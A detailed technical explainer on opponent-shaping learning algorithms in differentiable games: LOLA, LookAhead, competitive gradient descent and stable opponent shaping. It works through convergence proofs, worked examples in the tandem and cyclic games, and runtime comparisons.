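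Non-linear consistent pairs might preserve the SFPs of the tandem game, though the networks that COLA learned in the experiments did not. Consistent players can still converge to an SFP in other games. Willi and colleagues prove that in the cyclic game, with losses xy and −xy, the only linear consistent pair converges to the SFP from any starting point, for every positive α.

Their paper presents the proposition as contradicting a hypothesis from Letcher's thesis, that LOLA leaves SFPs because it misjudges its opponent. But Letcher made the more guarded claim that the failure comes "partly" from assuming a naive opponent, and warned that assuming an immediate response would spoil higher-order LOLA too.

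Correct prediction reduces the damage. Willi and colleagues' formula for linear solutions at any α puts the consistent players' rest points where s² − s = 2α, so each player's loss is 2α higher than at the corresponding SFP. At α = 0.1 the extra loss is 0.20, compared with 0.41 for exact LOLA, so about half of exact LOLA's extra loss comes from the naive-opponent assumption. That share approaches zero as α shrinks. At α = 0.01 the extra losses are 0.020 for the consistent players and 0.021 for exact LOLA.

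### What the expected reaction does

The second consistent pair, −(x + y − 2)/2, shows how a player can predict its opponent's step correctly and still go wrong. Suppose the players are at an SFP with α = 1. Player 1 correctly predicts that y will rise by 1/2. If it took this rise as given, it would expect x + y to be 1.5, its gradient would be 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, and it would lower x by 1.

But f₂ falls by ½ for every unit increase in x. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to offset half of any increase in x, and its gradient becomes 2 × 1.5 × ½ − 2 = −½. It raises x by ½ instead of lowering it by 1. The forecast is correct at the current value of x, but player 2 computes its step from that value, so player 1's change to x does not produce the offset it expected.

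There is one linear consistent pair for the tandem game that does preserve an SFP, and it fits this explanation. At α = 1/2, for any number c, the functions

f₁ = c − x and f₂ = 1 − c − y

satisfy both consistency equations and leave the players at the SFP (c, 1 − c). The limit of one SFP in the proposition is therefore attained. In this pair f₂ does not contain x and f₁ does not contain y, so neither player has a reaction to count on.

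LOLA leaves SFPs because each player builds the other's reaction into its own step, and it would do so even without the one-step delay in reactions. If the players took turns, so that each saw the other's latest parameters before moving, a LOLA player at an SFP would still take a step of α² times its entry in the shaping term χ, because that step depends only on the current parameters. The rest points would also stay the same, since they are the points where both players' steps are zero, whoever moves first.

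Economists have studied a similar idea for about a century. In a conjectural variations equilibrium, each player chooses its best action while conjecturing that the other's action is a function of its own. Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, describe one case as a game in which both players act as the leader and each treats the other as a follower. Two LOLA learners on the tandem are in a similar position. At a Nash equilibrium, each player instead takes the other's action as given. The two equilibria are defined by different conditions, so in general they are different points, even when the conjectures are correct. This makes it unsurprising that consistent players leave the fixed points of the game.

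LOLA players leave an SFP because of the reaction they expect from their opponent. Whether leaving raises their losses depends on the game and the opponent. In the tandem game, a LOLA player facing a naive learner lowers its loss by leaving. In the cyclic game with the losses changed to xy − y and −xy + x, if α is below 1/2, two LOLA players settle where both losses are negative, which is better for both than the zero losses at the SFP.

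### Why taking the step as given restores fixed points

Suppose that player 1 predicts a step Δ for player 2 and treats it as a constant when differentiating. This removes the shaping term, which comes from the derivative of the predicted step, and leaves the gradient ∇₁L¹ evaluated at (θ¹, θ² + Δ). At a fixed point of the game, player 2's naive gradient is zero, so a predicted naive step is zero too. Player 1's gradient is then ∇₁L¹ at the fixed point, which is also zero, so player 1 doesn't move.

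Letcher and colleagues justify the change by pointing out that an opponent cannot see the updated parameters until the next step. However, the predicted step must also be zero at fixed points. Soft second-order LOLA fails to preserve them because, although it takes the opponent's step as given, it predicts a LOLA step, which contains χ and can be nonzero there. The naive-opponent assumption is therefore useful here, even when it is false, because naive steps are zero at exactly the points that the players should keep.

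It is also possible to correct both assumptions and keep the fixed points. In competitive gradient descent (CGD), which Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed, the players' joint step is the Nash equilibrium of a simple local approximation to the game. Within that approximation, each player predicts the other's step correctly and takes it as given. If f is the vector of both steps, this means that f = −α(ξ + H_o f), and solving for f gives

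f = −α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ.

Wherever the inverse exists, this step is zero exactly when ξ is zero, so CGD stops at the game's fixed points and nowhere else. In the tandem game, each player's step is −2α(s − 1)/(1 + 2α), which is zero on the line of SFPs.

Schäfer and Anandkumar believed that expanding this formula in powers of α would reproduce LOLA and its higher orders. Willi and colleagues prove that it instead gives LookAhead and its higher orders, with no shaping term at any order. They also found that CGD players end up defecting in the IPD.

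## How does LookAhead keep stable fixed points?

A LookAhead player predicts that its opponent will take a naive step, treats that step as a constant, and follows its own gradient at the opponent's predicted position. This removes LOLA's shaping term χ, which pushes players off stable fixed points (SFPs).

### From the prediction to the update

A program holds the predicted step constant with the stop-gradient operator, ⊥. The expression ⊥f has the same value as f, but the software sets its derivative to zero. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, this operation is called "detach". Letcher points out that ⊥ is a computational instruction and not a well-defined mathematical operator, since functions that are equal everywhere also have equal derivatives.

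With two players, player 1 minimises

L¹(θ¹, θ² − α⊥∇₂L²),

which differs from LOLA's objective only by the symbol ⊥. A first-order expansion gives L¹ − α∇₂L¹ · ⊥∇₂L². The second factor of the dot product now has derivative zero, so the shaping term drops out:

∇₁L¹ − α(∇₁₂L¹)∇₂L².

Stacking the players' gradients gives LookAhead's vector form, (I − αH_o)ξ. H_o has an entry for every pair of parameters belonging to different players, but a program can avoid building it by computing the dot product ∇₂L¹ · ⊥∇₂L² and then differentiating the result. According to Letcher, the amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not its square.

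LookAhead multiplies ξ by the matrix I − αH_o, so players stay at every fixed point of the game, where ξ = 0. If this matrix is invertible, they stop nowhere else. It is invertible unless 1/α is an eigenvalue of H_o.

In the tandem game, each player's LookAhead gradient is 2(1 − 2α)(s − 1), where s = x + y and the SFPs form the line s = 1. Each step multiplies the gap s − 1 by 1 − 4α(1 − 2α), which is 0.68 at α = 0.1. The players reach the same SFP as naive learners from the same start, a little more slowly, and avoid LOLA's extra loss of 4/9. But H_o has the eigenvalue 2, so I − αH_o is not invertible at α = 1/2. Both gradients are then zero everywhere, and the players stay where they start. Above 1/2, they move away from the line. LookAhead therefore needs a small α even in this game, where it has no other problems.

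### Zhang and Lesser's policy prediction

Letcher arrived at this rule independently and later found it in Zhang and Lesser's *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010), which studied two players who repeatedly play a game with two actions each. Each player adjusts its probability of choosing the first action by following the gradient of its payoff, evaluated at the probability it forecasts for the opponent. The step size is set separately from the prediction length, which determines how far ahead the player forecasts.

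Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) proved in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* that plain gradient learners' average payoffs in these games converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, though their strategies may cycle forever. Zhang and Lesser proved that with infinitely small steps and a short enough prediction, the strategies also converge from any starting point. Their theorem also covers the case where only one player predicts and the other follows its plain gradient.

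The proof considers cases according to the eigenvalues of the dynamics. In games like matching pennies, plain gradient learning has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so the players circle the fixed point. Prediction adds a negative real part proportional to the prediction length, which makes them spiral inward.

Letcher and colleagues later proved convergence for finite step sizes in a far larger class of games, with any number of players and parameters. Their result is local and concerns stable fixed points, while Zhang and Lesser's is global and concerns Nash equilibria, so neither theorem implies the other.

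Letcher gave LookAhead its name, which is easily confused with that of the unrelated optimiser in *Lookahead Optimizer* (2019). That optimiser trains a single neural network by running an ordinary optimiser for k steps and then moving the stored weights part of the way towards the result. It does not predict an opponent. *Understanding Lookahead Dynamics Through Laplace Transform* (2025) and *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) apply it to games. The latter also spells it "LookAhead", but its convergence results concern the optimiser, not the update (I − αH_o)ξ.

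### The cyclic game

In the cyclic game, with losses xy and −xy, the simultaneous gradient is ξ = (y, −x) and H_oξ = (−x, −y). The LookAhead gradient is therefore (y + αx, −x + αy), and one step takes the players from (x, y) to

((1 − α²)x − αy, (1 − α²)y + αx).

When we square and add the new coordinates, the cross terms cancel, leaving the old squared distance from the origin multiplied by (1 − α²)² + α² = 1 − α² + α⁴. This factor, which also follows from a more general formula by Willi and colleagues, is below 1 whenever α is between 0 and 1.

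| Method | Factor on squared distance | Distance after 100 steps, α = 0.1 | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 + α² | 164% of the start | no α |
| LookAhead | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 61% | α below 1 |
| LOLA | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 22% | α below about 0.87 |

LOLA is faster at small α because the game is zero-sum, and its shaping term here doubles the correction −αH_oξ.

If the learning rate η differs from the look-ahead rate α, the LookAhead factor becomes (1 − ηα)² + η². This is below 1 only if η < 2α/(1 + α²), so α must be more than about half of η. The requirement is stricter when only one player looks ahead and the other learns naively. These two players stay on an ellipse around the origin when α = η, and converge only if α is larger than η. Zhang and Lesser's theorem about mixed pairs meets this condition automatically because it assumes infinitely small steps.

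Song, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, extended policy prediction to finite steps and to larger games, including all two-player zero-sum matrix games. Their stated conditions limit the step size and the prediction length separately, which is not enough to guarantee convergence. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, a step size of 0.2 and a prediction length of 0.02 satisfy all the conditions, but the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 52 per cent per step until the players' probabilities reach their limits. With the same step size and a prediction length of 0.2, the squared distance shrinks by 23 per cent per step.

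### From convergence to eigenvalues

The calculation for the cyclic game was easy because H is a constant two-by-two matrix. For other games, Letcher and colleagues use Ostrowski's theorem, a standard result about repeating the same step. If the step leaves a point unchanged, and every eigenvalue of the step's derivative matrix there has magnitude below 1, then players who start close enough to the point converge to it, and their distance from it shrinks at least geometrically in the long run.

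Near a fixed point, one LookAhead step turns a small displacement δ into (I − αG)δ, where

G = (I − αH_o)H.

H_o may itself vary with the parameters, but its derivative enters only multiplied by ξ, which is zero at the fixed point. (For this derivative to exist, the proof assumes losses with three continuous derivatives.) An eigenvalue a + ib of G becomes the eigenvalue 1 − α(a + ib) of the step, with squared magnitude

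1 − 2αa + α²(a² + b²).

This is below 1 exactly when a is positive and α is less than 2a/(a² + b²). The main task is therefore to show that every eigenvalue of G has a positive real part, a property called positive stability.

Naive learning uses H where LookAhead uses G. In the cyclic game, the eigenvalues of H are ±i, with zero real part. Looking ahead adds α to the real part, so the eigenvalues of G are α ± i.

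### Two simpler arguments that fail

One natural approach would be to compute the eigenvalues of G from those of H. This works for a variant in Letcher's thesis, symmetric lookahead, in which each player anticipates its own naive step as well as its opponent's. The gradient is then (I − αH)ξ, and an eigenvalue a + ib of H produces an eigenvalue of (I − αH)H with real part

a(1 − αa) + αb².

At an SFP, a is never negative, and if H is invertible then a and b are not both zero. So the real part is positive for small enough α, which completes the proof. In LookAhead, however, H_o replaces the first H. H_o and H generally have different eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues do not combine in this way.

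Another approach would be to show that G is positive definite, meaning that uᵀGu > 0 for every non-zero u, since every positive definite matrix is positive stable. According to Letcher and colleagues, this works for two-by-two matrices. They give a counterexample with four players who control one parameter each. Each row of its H shows how one player's gradient responds to the four parameters:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
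|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's gradient** | 9 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| **Player 2's gradient** | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 3's gradient** | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 4's gradient** | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

This H meets the conditions for an SFP because uᵀHu equals (−3u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)², which is never negative, and H is invertible. But for u = (3, 12, 2, −5), uᵀHu is zero and uᵀGu is −66α, so players who start at this displacement from the SFP move farther away on their first step, however small α is. The eigenvalues of G still have positive real parts for small α, so players who start close enough eventually converge, although ordinary distance from the SFP is a poor measure of their progress.

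### A change of basis

Let H_d contain the diagonal blocks of H, which hold each player's curvature in its own parameters. Since H_o = H − H_d,

G = (I + αH_d)H − αH².

At an SFP, H_d is symmetric and positive semi-definite, so I + αH_d has a symmetric, invertible square root M, with M² = I + αH_d. Describing displacements by M⁻¹δ instead of δ replaces G by M⁻¹GM. A change of basis leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so it is enough to show that M⁻¹GM is positive definite. This matrix equals

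MHM − αM⁻¹H²M.

The first part is nonnegative in every direction u, since uᵀMHMu = (Mu)ᵀH(Mu). The matrix H is the sum of a symmetric matrix S and an antisymmetric matrix A, and M differs from I only by terms of order α. The second part therefore contributes α(|Au|² − |Su|²) plus terms of order α².

Suppose first that uᵀSu is positive. As α shrinks, the first part stays near uᵀSu and the second part goes to zero, so the sum is positive for small α.

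Now suppose uᵀSu is zero. Since S is positive semi-definite, Su is also zero, so Hu = Au. H is invertible, so Au is not zero, and the second part contributes α|Au|², which is positive and outweighs the terms of order α². In these directions, naive learning only rotates the players around the fixed point, while LookAhead's correction moves them towards it.

In the new basis, the squared length of a displacement is δᵀ(I + αH_d)⁻¹δ. This gives less weight to parameters in which a player's own loss curves steeply. In the four-player example, the first player's curvature is 9 and the others' is 1, so the first player's displacement counts for less. The displacement that gave −66α before gives +222α in the new measure, to first order.

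Two steps of the published proof need repair, though the result survives.

- **One α for all directions.** The argument finds a small enough α for each direction u separately, but the theorem needs a single α for all of them. The paper's lemma for this step is false. The function |α − u|, for u between 0 and 1, is positive for all small enough positive α at any given u, but no single range of α works for every u. The proof can instead divide unit vectors by the length of Su. Where Su is short, |Au| has a positive lower bound because H is invertible. Where Su is long, uᵀSu has one. Each bound gives a limit on α that doesn't depend on the direction.
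- **The same α twice.** The limit 2a/(a² + b²) on the learning rate depends on the eigenvalues of G, which themselves change with α. In the cyclic game, for example, a equals α, so the limit shrinks along with the learning rate. The paper treats it as fixed. A first-order calculation shows that an eigenvalue ib of H gives G an eigenvalue with real part close to αb². The limit is then close to 2α, about twice the learning rate in use.

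LookAhead therefore converges locally to an SFP if H is invertible there, the losses are smooth enough and α is small enough. The invertibility condition excludes lines of SFPs such as the one in the tandem game, even though LookAhead converges to that line.

### How small must α be?

The proof gives no formula for the largest safe α, so Letcher estimated it numerically. Letcher generated a million random matrices H that satisfy the theorem's conditions, for games with two to five players and one to four parameters per player. For each matrix, Letcher searched for the largest bound, up to a maximum of 10, below which every α makes G positive stable.

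| Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 10 (the cap) |

Letcher concludes that α ≈ 0.1 is likely to guarantee convergence. That is plausible for matrices like these, but the minimum shows that it fails for some of them. The bound also depends on the scale of the losses, since multiplying every loss by ten multiplies H by ten and divides the bound by ten. The random matrices had entries between −1 and 1, so the median is a poor guide to the bound for a neural network whose losses curve much more steeply.

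The search tested whether G is positive stable, but not whether the learning rate is small enough for the players to converge. In the cyclic game, every positive α passes this test, but LookAhead converges only for α below 1 when α is both the look-ahead rate and the learning rate. The bounds therefore apply most directly to the look-ahead rate when practitioners can reduce the learning rate separately.

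### The link to competitive gradient descent

Competitive gradient descent (CGD) leads to the same update by another route. In *Competitive Gradient Descent*, Schäfer and Anandkumar observe that linear approximations of the losses cannot represent any interaction between the players. They therefore use a bilinear approximation, which adds the products of one player's changes with the other's. The resulting step is −α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ. If αH_o is small, the inverse has the expansion

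I − αH_o + α²H_o² − …

Keeping only the first two terms gives −α(I − αH_o)ξ. This linearised CGD is exactly LookAhead. Willi and colleagues showed that it differs from LOLA using the tandem game, where the two updates agree only on the line x + y = 0. Keeping more terms gives higher-order LookAhead, in which each player predicts that its opponent will take a LookAhead step of the next lower order and treats that step as fixed.

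In the cyclic game, the full CGD step divides the squared distance by 1 + α². LookAhead multiplies it by 1 − α² + α⁴, the first three terms of the series for 1/(1 + α²). CGD therefore converges in this game for every positive α, while LookAhead converges only when α < 1. CGD also avoids the freeze in the tandem game at α = 1/2, but its players must solve a system of linear equations at every step.

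Without χ, none of these updates shapes the opponent's learning. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead players mostly defect.

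## How does stable opponent shaping combine LOLA and LookAhead?

LOLA's update is LookAhead's update plus the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues wanted to keep the cooperation that shaping produces without the arrogance. Their method, stable opponent shaping (SOS), adds only a fraction p of the shaping term to LookAhead's update and recalculates p at every step.

### The mixed update

Let ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ be LookAhead's gradient. The mixed gradient is

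ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − pαχ.

With p = 0 this is LookAhead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA. Letcher and colleagues call the values in between p-LOLA.

The fraction has a simple meaning for a single player. After the first-order expansion, player 1 minimises

L¹ − αp∇₂L¹ · ∇₂L² − α(1 − p)∇₂L¹ · ⊥∇₂L²,

where the stop-gradient operator ⊥ holds the predicted step constant. Player 1 therefore expects a share p of the opponent's step to react to its own parameters, and takes the rest as given.

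A program can compute the shaping term without building H_o, using the same method as for H_oξ but with ⊥ on the other factor. Differentiating ⊥∇₂L¹ · ∇₂L² with respect to θ¹ gives player 1's entry in χ.

### Why p cannot stay constant

At a fixed point ξ is zero, so the mixed gradient is −pαχ. Any constant p above zero therefore moves the players away, unless χ happens to be zero there too. In the tandem game, where s = x + y and the stable fixed points (SFPs) lie on the line s = 1, players with a constant p come to rest at

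s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 2α − 2pα).

With α = 0.1, LOLA's extra loss of 0.444 per player falls to 0.163 at p = 0.5 and 0.026 at p = 0.1, and reaches zero only at p = 0. A constant p small enough to make the extra loss negligible also removes nearly all of the shaping that was the reason for mixing the two methods.

Two-player zero-sum games and fully cooperative games are exceptions, because in them χ is zero wherever ξ is. Letcher's proof that LOLA converges locally in these games covers every constant p from 0 to 1. In the cooperative case, the mixed update is LookAhead with the look-ahead rate raised from α to (1 + p)α.

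For other games, p has to change during learning. The simplest way is a schedule such as p = 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so that the players shape each other early and converge later. Letcher rejected this because any particular schedule is arbitrary and may shrink p too slowly for convergence or too fast for useful shaping. A schedule that only shrinks p also cannot restore the shaping if the players need it again.

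Such a schedule can converge slowly, as it does in the tandem game. With α = 0.1 and p = 1/t, the sum s is still about 0.0026 above 1 after 100 steps, because the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. LookAhead would multiply the gap by 0.68 at every step, leaving nothing measurable after 100 steps.

Letcher also considered having each player compare the step it predicted with the step its opponent took, and lower p when the two differ. At LOLA's rest point in the tandem game, each player keeps predicting that its opponent will retreat, but the opponent never does, so this rule would lower p. Letcher set the idea aside as ad hoc.

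### Two limits on p

SOS instead calculates two upper limits on p from the current gradients and uses the smaller one. We call these limits the "alignment rule" and the "norm rule" here.

**The alignment rule** compares the shaping part of the gradient, −αχ, with LookAhead's gradient ξ₀. Their dot product is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, within 90 degrees of each other. If it is positive or zero, shaping does not oppose LookAhead, and the limit p₁ is 1. If it is negative, the limit is

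p₁ = min{1, a‖ξ₀‖² / (αχ · ξ₀)},

where ‖ξ₀‖ is the length of ξ₀ and a is a constant between 0 and 1. In both cases, substituting p₁ or anything smaller into the mixed gradient gives

ξ_p · ξ₀ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖².

The constant a is thus the largest share of the LookAhead step that shaping may cancel. With a = 0.5, at least half of that step remains. The rule doesn't restrict movement at right angles to ξ₀, so a shaping term perpendicular to ξ₀ can be applied in full.

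**The norm rule** reduces shaping near fixed points. It sets the limit p₂ to 1 when ‖ξ‖, the length of ξ, is at least b (another constant between 0 and 1), and to ‖ξ‖² when it is below b. The limit therefore drops abruptly from 1 to b² as ‖ξ‖ falls below b. At a fixed point p₂ is zero, so the players stay there.

The full algorithm is short.

1. Choose a and b, and start from random parameters θ.
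2. Compute ξ, ξ₀ and χ at the current parameters.
3. Set p₁ by the alignment rule.
4. Set p₂ by the norm rule.
5. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and replace θ with θ − α(ξ₀ − pαχ).
6. Return to line 2 until learning ends.

In line 3, the algorithm as printed in the 2018 paper sets p₁ to 1 only if the dot product is strictly positive, so it divides by zero when the product is zero, as it is at every fixed point. The paper's main text avoids this problem by also setting p₁ to 1 when the product is zero.

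Letcher and colleagues used a = 0.5 in both the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) and the tandem game, with b = 0.1 in the IPD and b = 0.5 in the tandem game. They kept b small in the IPD so that shaping would not fade near poor SFPs. The constant a is a unitless fraction, but the right b also depends on the units of the losses, since multiplying every loss by ten makes ξ ten times as long.

### One step in the tandem game

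Suppose two SOS players are at x = y = 0.55, with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. The sum s is 1.1, slightly above the line of SFPs.

Each player's naive gradient is 2(s − 1) = 0.2. LookAhead's gradient is 2(1 − 2α)(s − 1) = 0.16 for each player, so LookAhead would lower both parameters. The shaping part is −4αs = −0.44 for each player. It has the opposite sign and is almost three times as large as LookAhead's gradient, so LOLA players accelerate here.

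The dot product of the shaping part with LookAhead's gradient is 2 × (−0.44) × 0.16 = −0.1408, and the squared length of LookAhead's gradient is 2 × 0.16² = 0.0512. The alignment rule therefore gives

p₁ = 0.5 × 0.0512 / 0.1408 ≈ 0.18.

The length of ξ is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. This is below b, so the norm rule gives p₂ = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The smaller limit is 0.08, and each player's mixed gradient is

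0.16 − 0.08 × 0.44 ≈ 0.125.

Both players lower their parameters by about 0.0125, and s falls from 1.1 to about 1.075. LookAhead would have lowered it a little further, to 1.068, while LOLA would have raised it to 1.156. The next steps continue in the same way:

| Steps taken | Sum s under SOS | p for the next step | Sum s under LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 0.080 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 1.075 | 0.045 | 1.156 |
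| 2 | 1.055 | 0.024 | 1.199 |
| 3 | 1.039 | 0.012 | 1.231 |

As p shrinks, the SOS players behave more like LookAhead players. The first step leaves 75 per cent of the gap between s and 1, the third leaves 72 per cent, and the share left by each step approaches LookAhead's 68 per cent.

Below the line, shaping and LookAhead both raise x and y. At s = 0.5, the dot product is positive and the norm of ξ exceeds b, so p is 1 and SOS takes a full LOLA step. This step raises s to 0.70, while a LookAhead step would raise it to 0.66. The players keep taking LOLA steps until s passes about 0.82, where the norm rule cuts p to 0.25 or less.

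### Why SOS needs both rules

Either rule alone leaves part of LOLA's problem in place, and the tandem game with the same settings shows both failures.

With only the norm rule, players who start at s = 2 would follow LOLA down to its rest point, s = 4/3, and stay there. The length of ξ at that point is 0.94, well above b, so the norm rule would not reduce p. The alignment rule does reduce it. Because the shaping part exactly cancels LookAhead's gradient at s = 4/3, the rule sets p to 0.5, which leaves half of that gradient. The players then move down to s = 1.28 and continue towards the line. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments, SOS players who started at LOLA's rest points also left them and reached lower losses.

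With only the alignment rule, players at an SFP would not stay there. LookAhead's gradient is zero at s = 1, so its dot product with any vector is also zero. The rule therefore permits p = 1, and the players take a full LOLA step to 1.08. From there they would drift back towards the line. Despite many attempts, Letcher could not find a game in which the alignment rule alone failed to converge, but could not prove convergence either. Staying within 90 degrees of a convergent method's direction does not ensure convergence, because the two directions can lead to different places.

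### Local convergence to stable fixed points

Letcher and colleagues prove three theorems about SOS, all of which hold for any a and b between 0 and 1 if α is small enough. The first is that SOS converges locally to SFPs, and its proof uses the norm rule.

Close to a fixed point, ξ is shorter than b, so p is at most ‖ξ‖². The length of ξ is at most roughly proportional to the players' distance from the fixed point. When that distance halves, the bound on the shaping part pαχ falls to about a quarter, while LookAhead's part only halves.

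A term that shrinks with the square of the distance has zero derivative at the point itself. The derivative of the mixed gradient there is consequently

(I − αH_o)H,

the same matrix as for LookAhead. The rest of LookAhead's proof, with its condition that H is invertible, therefore applies to SOS too, and the long-run speed of convergence is also the same.

Letcher explains the square in the norm rule as a way to make p differentiable, because the length of a vector has a kink at zero. The square also ensures that LookAhead's part dominates the shaping part near the fixed point. If p were equal to ‖ξ‖, both parts would shrink in proportion to the distance from that point, and shaping could cancel a fixed share of LookAhead's pull however close the players came. Just above the line in the tandem game, with α = 0.1, that share would be about 71 per cent unless the alignment rule reduced it.

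Near the SFP, any α small enough to meet LookAhead's conditions on the eigenvalues and learning rate is also small enough for SOS. The two methods can still differ in how close to the SFP the players must start. Letcher notes that a small b may shrink the region of suitable starting points, because players then begin to reduce the shaping only when the norm of ξ is already small.

### Convergence only to fixed points

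Local convergence to SFPs does not rule out convergence to other points. The second theorem states that if SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game. The alignment rule gives SOS this guarantee, which LOLA lacks.

If the players converge to a point, their steps shrink to zero, and so does the mixed gradient ξ_p. Its dot product with ξ₀ then also approaches zero. But the alignment rule keeps this product at or above (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖², so ξ₀ must be zero at the limit. Since ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ and I − αH_o is invertible for small α, ξ is zero there too. This inequality is enough to prove the result without the separate cases that the published proof uses for the limit of p.

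The alignment rule measures alignment against LookAhead's direction, not the naive gradient, and the two can point in different directions when the look-ahead rate is large. In the tandem game with α = 0.6 and s = 1.1, the naive gradient is 0.2 for each player, but LookAhead's is −0.04. LookAhead players therefore move away from the line, and SOS players do the same because of the alignment rule.

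*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* found a case of this in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. In the paper's version, each player could predict the other's choice. With first-order updates and a large look-ahead rate, both SOS players could end up driving straight. Each expected the other to swerve, so LookAhead's gradient no longer pointed towards swerving, although the naive gradient did. When the paper used SOS without the first-order expansion, one player swerved and the other drove straight.

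### Avoiding strict saddles

The third theorem is that players who start at a random point near a given strict saddle have zero probability of converging to it if α is small enough.

For example, the origin is a strict saddle in the game where both losses equal xy. SOS players converge to it if they start exactly on the diagonal x = y, but not if they start slightly off it. The diagonal is a line in a plane, so a random starting point has zero probability of being on it.

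The proof extends this picture to other games in three steps.

- **The derivative.** Near any fixed point, the alignment limit p₁ shrinks no faster than in proportion to ‖ξ‖, while p₂ shrinks like ‖ξ‖². The norm rule therefore sets p close to the point, and p = ‖ξ‖² is a smooth function. As at an SFP, one step multiplies a small displacement by I − α(I − αH_o)H.
- **An expanding direction.** H has an eigenvalue with negative real part, and for small α the matrix (I − αH_o)H has one too. If that eigenvalue is −r + iq, with r positive, the step has the eigenvalue 1 + αr − iαq. Its magnitude is greater than 1, so displacements grow in at least one direction.
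- **The stable manifold theorem.** This standard result about repeated smooth steps says that all points which remain near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. In the example, the surface is the diagonal. Such a surface has zero volume.

Players might start off the surface and land on it later, but the starting points from which this happens have zero volume. Near the saddle, the step has a smooth inverse for small α, so tracing a set of zero volume back through one step gives another set of zero volume. Combining these sets for every possible number of steps still gives zero volume, so the probability of converging to the saddle is zero.

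### A separate p for each player

The version of SOS described so far uses a single p for all players. Calculating p requires combining every player's gradients, and all the players must then use the result. This is easy in a simulation where one program trains everyone, but less natural for agents that belong to different owners.

Letcher therefore describes a version in which each player sets its own p and may choose its own a and b. Player i applies the alignment rule to its own entries of ξ₀ and χ, and the norm rule to its own entries of ξ. One player can then shape at full strength while another has nearly stopped shaping. In the tandem example at s = 1.1, each player uses only its own naive gradient of 0.2, so the norm rule gives p = 0.04 instead of the shared value of 0.08, and s falls to 1.072 instead of 1.075.

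*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* used this version because its two learners represent separate principals, who cannot be assumed to coordinate. Players that set p separately still need information about each other because, as Lee and colleagues point out, SOS requires the opponent's parameters and payoffs.

Letcher states that the three guarantees carry over to this version if one applies each argument to one player at a time, but only two of them do. Each player's alignment rule forces its own part of ξ₀ to zero at any limit, so the players can still converge only to fixed points. Local convergence also still holds, because each player's shaping part shrinks with the square of the distance to the fixed point, and Ostrowski's theorem requires a derivative only at that point.

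The published proof for strict saddles does not carry over to separate values of p for each player, because it requires p to be smooth near the saddle and a player's own p may jump there. Suppose the losses are xy − y and xy − x, so that the origin is a strict saddle. Player 1's part of LookAhead's gradient ξ₀ is y − αx, and its shaping part near the origin is close to α. If y is slightly above αx, the two parts have the same sign and player 1 uses p = y². If y is slightly below αx, their signs differ and the alignment rule pushes p almost to zero. This jump occurs along the line y = αx, however close to the origin. A shared p does not jump near the saddle, because ξ₀ as a whole is zero only at the saddle itself, while one player's part can be zero elsewhere. Another proof might still establish the result for separate values of p.

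### Running time

SOS computes the same gradients as LOLA. Each step adds only three dot products, which are used to set p. The computation for each dot product grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Letcher timed the methods on three repeated games: matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each figure is the total time in seconds for 300 runs of 500 steps.

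| Game | Naive learning | LookAhead | LOLA | SOS | SOS relative to LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 101.3 | 128.6 | 150.4 | 170.3 | +13% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 101.6 | 128.3 | 149.2 | 167.5 | +12% |
| Stag hunt | 102.4 | 127.6 | 150.7 | 166.4 | +10% |

SOS took 10 to 13 per cent longer than LOLA, and roughly two thirds longer than naive learning. The players in these games have only ten parameters in total, and the extra time is about a tenth of a millisecond per step. Most of it is probably the fixed overhead of running a few more operations in software, so the percentages are a poor guide to the slowdown for large neural networks.

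## How far do the convergence guarantees reach?

The theorems about stable opponent shaping (SOS) guarantee convergence to a stable fixed point (SFP) only if the players start close enough to it, α is small enough, and H is invertible at the SFP. Every player must also use SOS and compute exact gradients. The two best-known tests of SOS, in the tandem game and the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), each break at least one of these conditions.

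### Starting close enough

In the cyclic game, with losses xy and −xy, one can calculate how close is close enough. According to Willi and colleagues, one step of the mixed update multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

1 − (1 + 2p)α² + (1 + p)²α⁴.

At α = 0.9, this factor is 0.85 for p = 0, so LookAhead converges from any start. For p = 1 it is 1.19, so LOLA diverges.

SOS switches between these two behaviours. The alignment rule never restricts p in this game, because shaping and LookAhead always point within 90 degrees of each other. The norm rule reduces p only when ‖ξ‖, which here equals the distance from the origin, is below b (set to 0.1 in the IPD experiments). SOS players who start within distance b of the origin therefore converge to it, while players who start farther away take full LOLA steps and spiral outwards forever. The same happens for any α between about 0.87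 and 1.

### Games in which no reasonable algorithm converges

Gradient descent on a single loss converges to some fixed point from any start if α is small enough and the loss rises without limit in every direction and meets mild smoothness conditions. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no comparable guarantee is possible for games.

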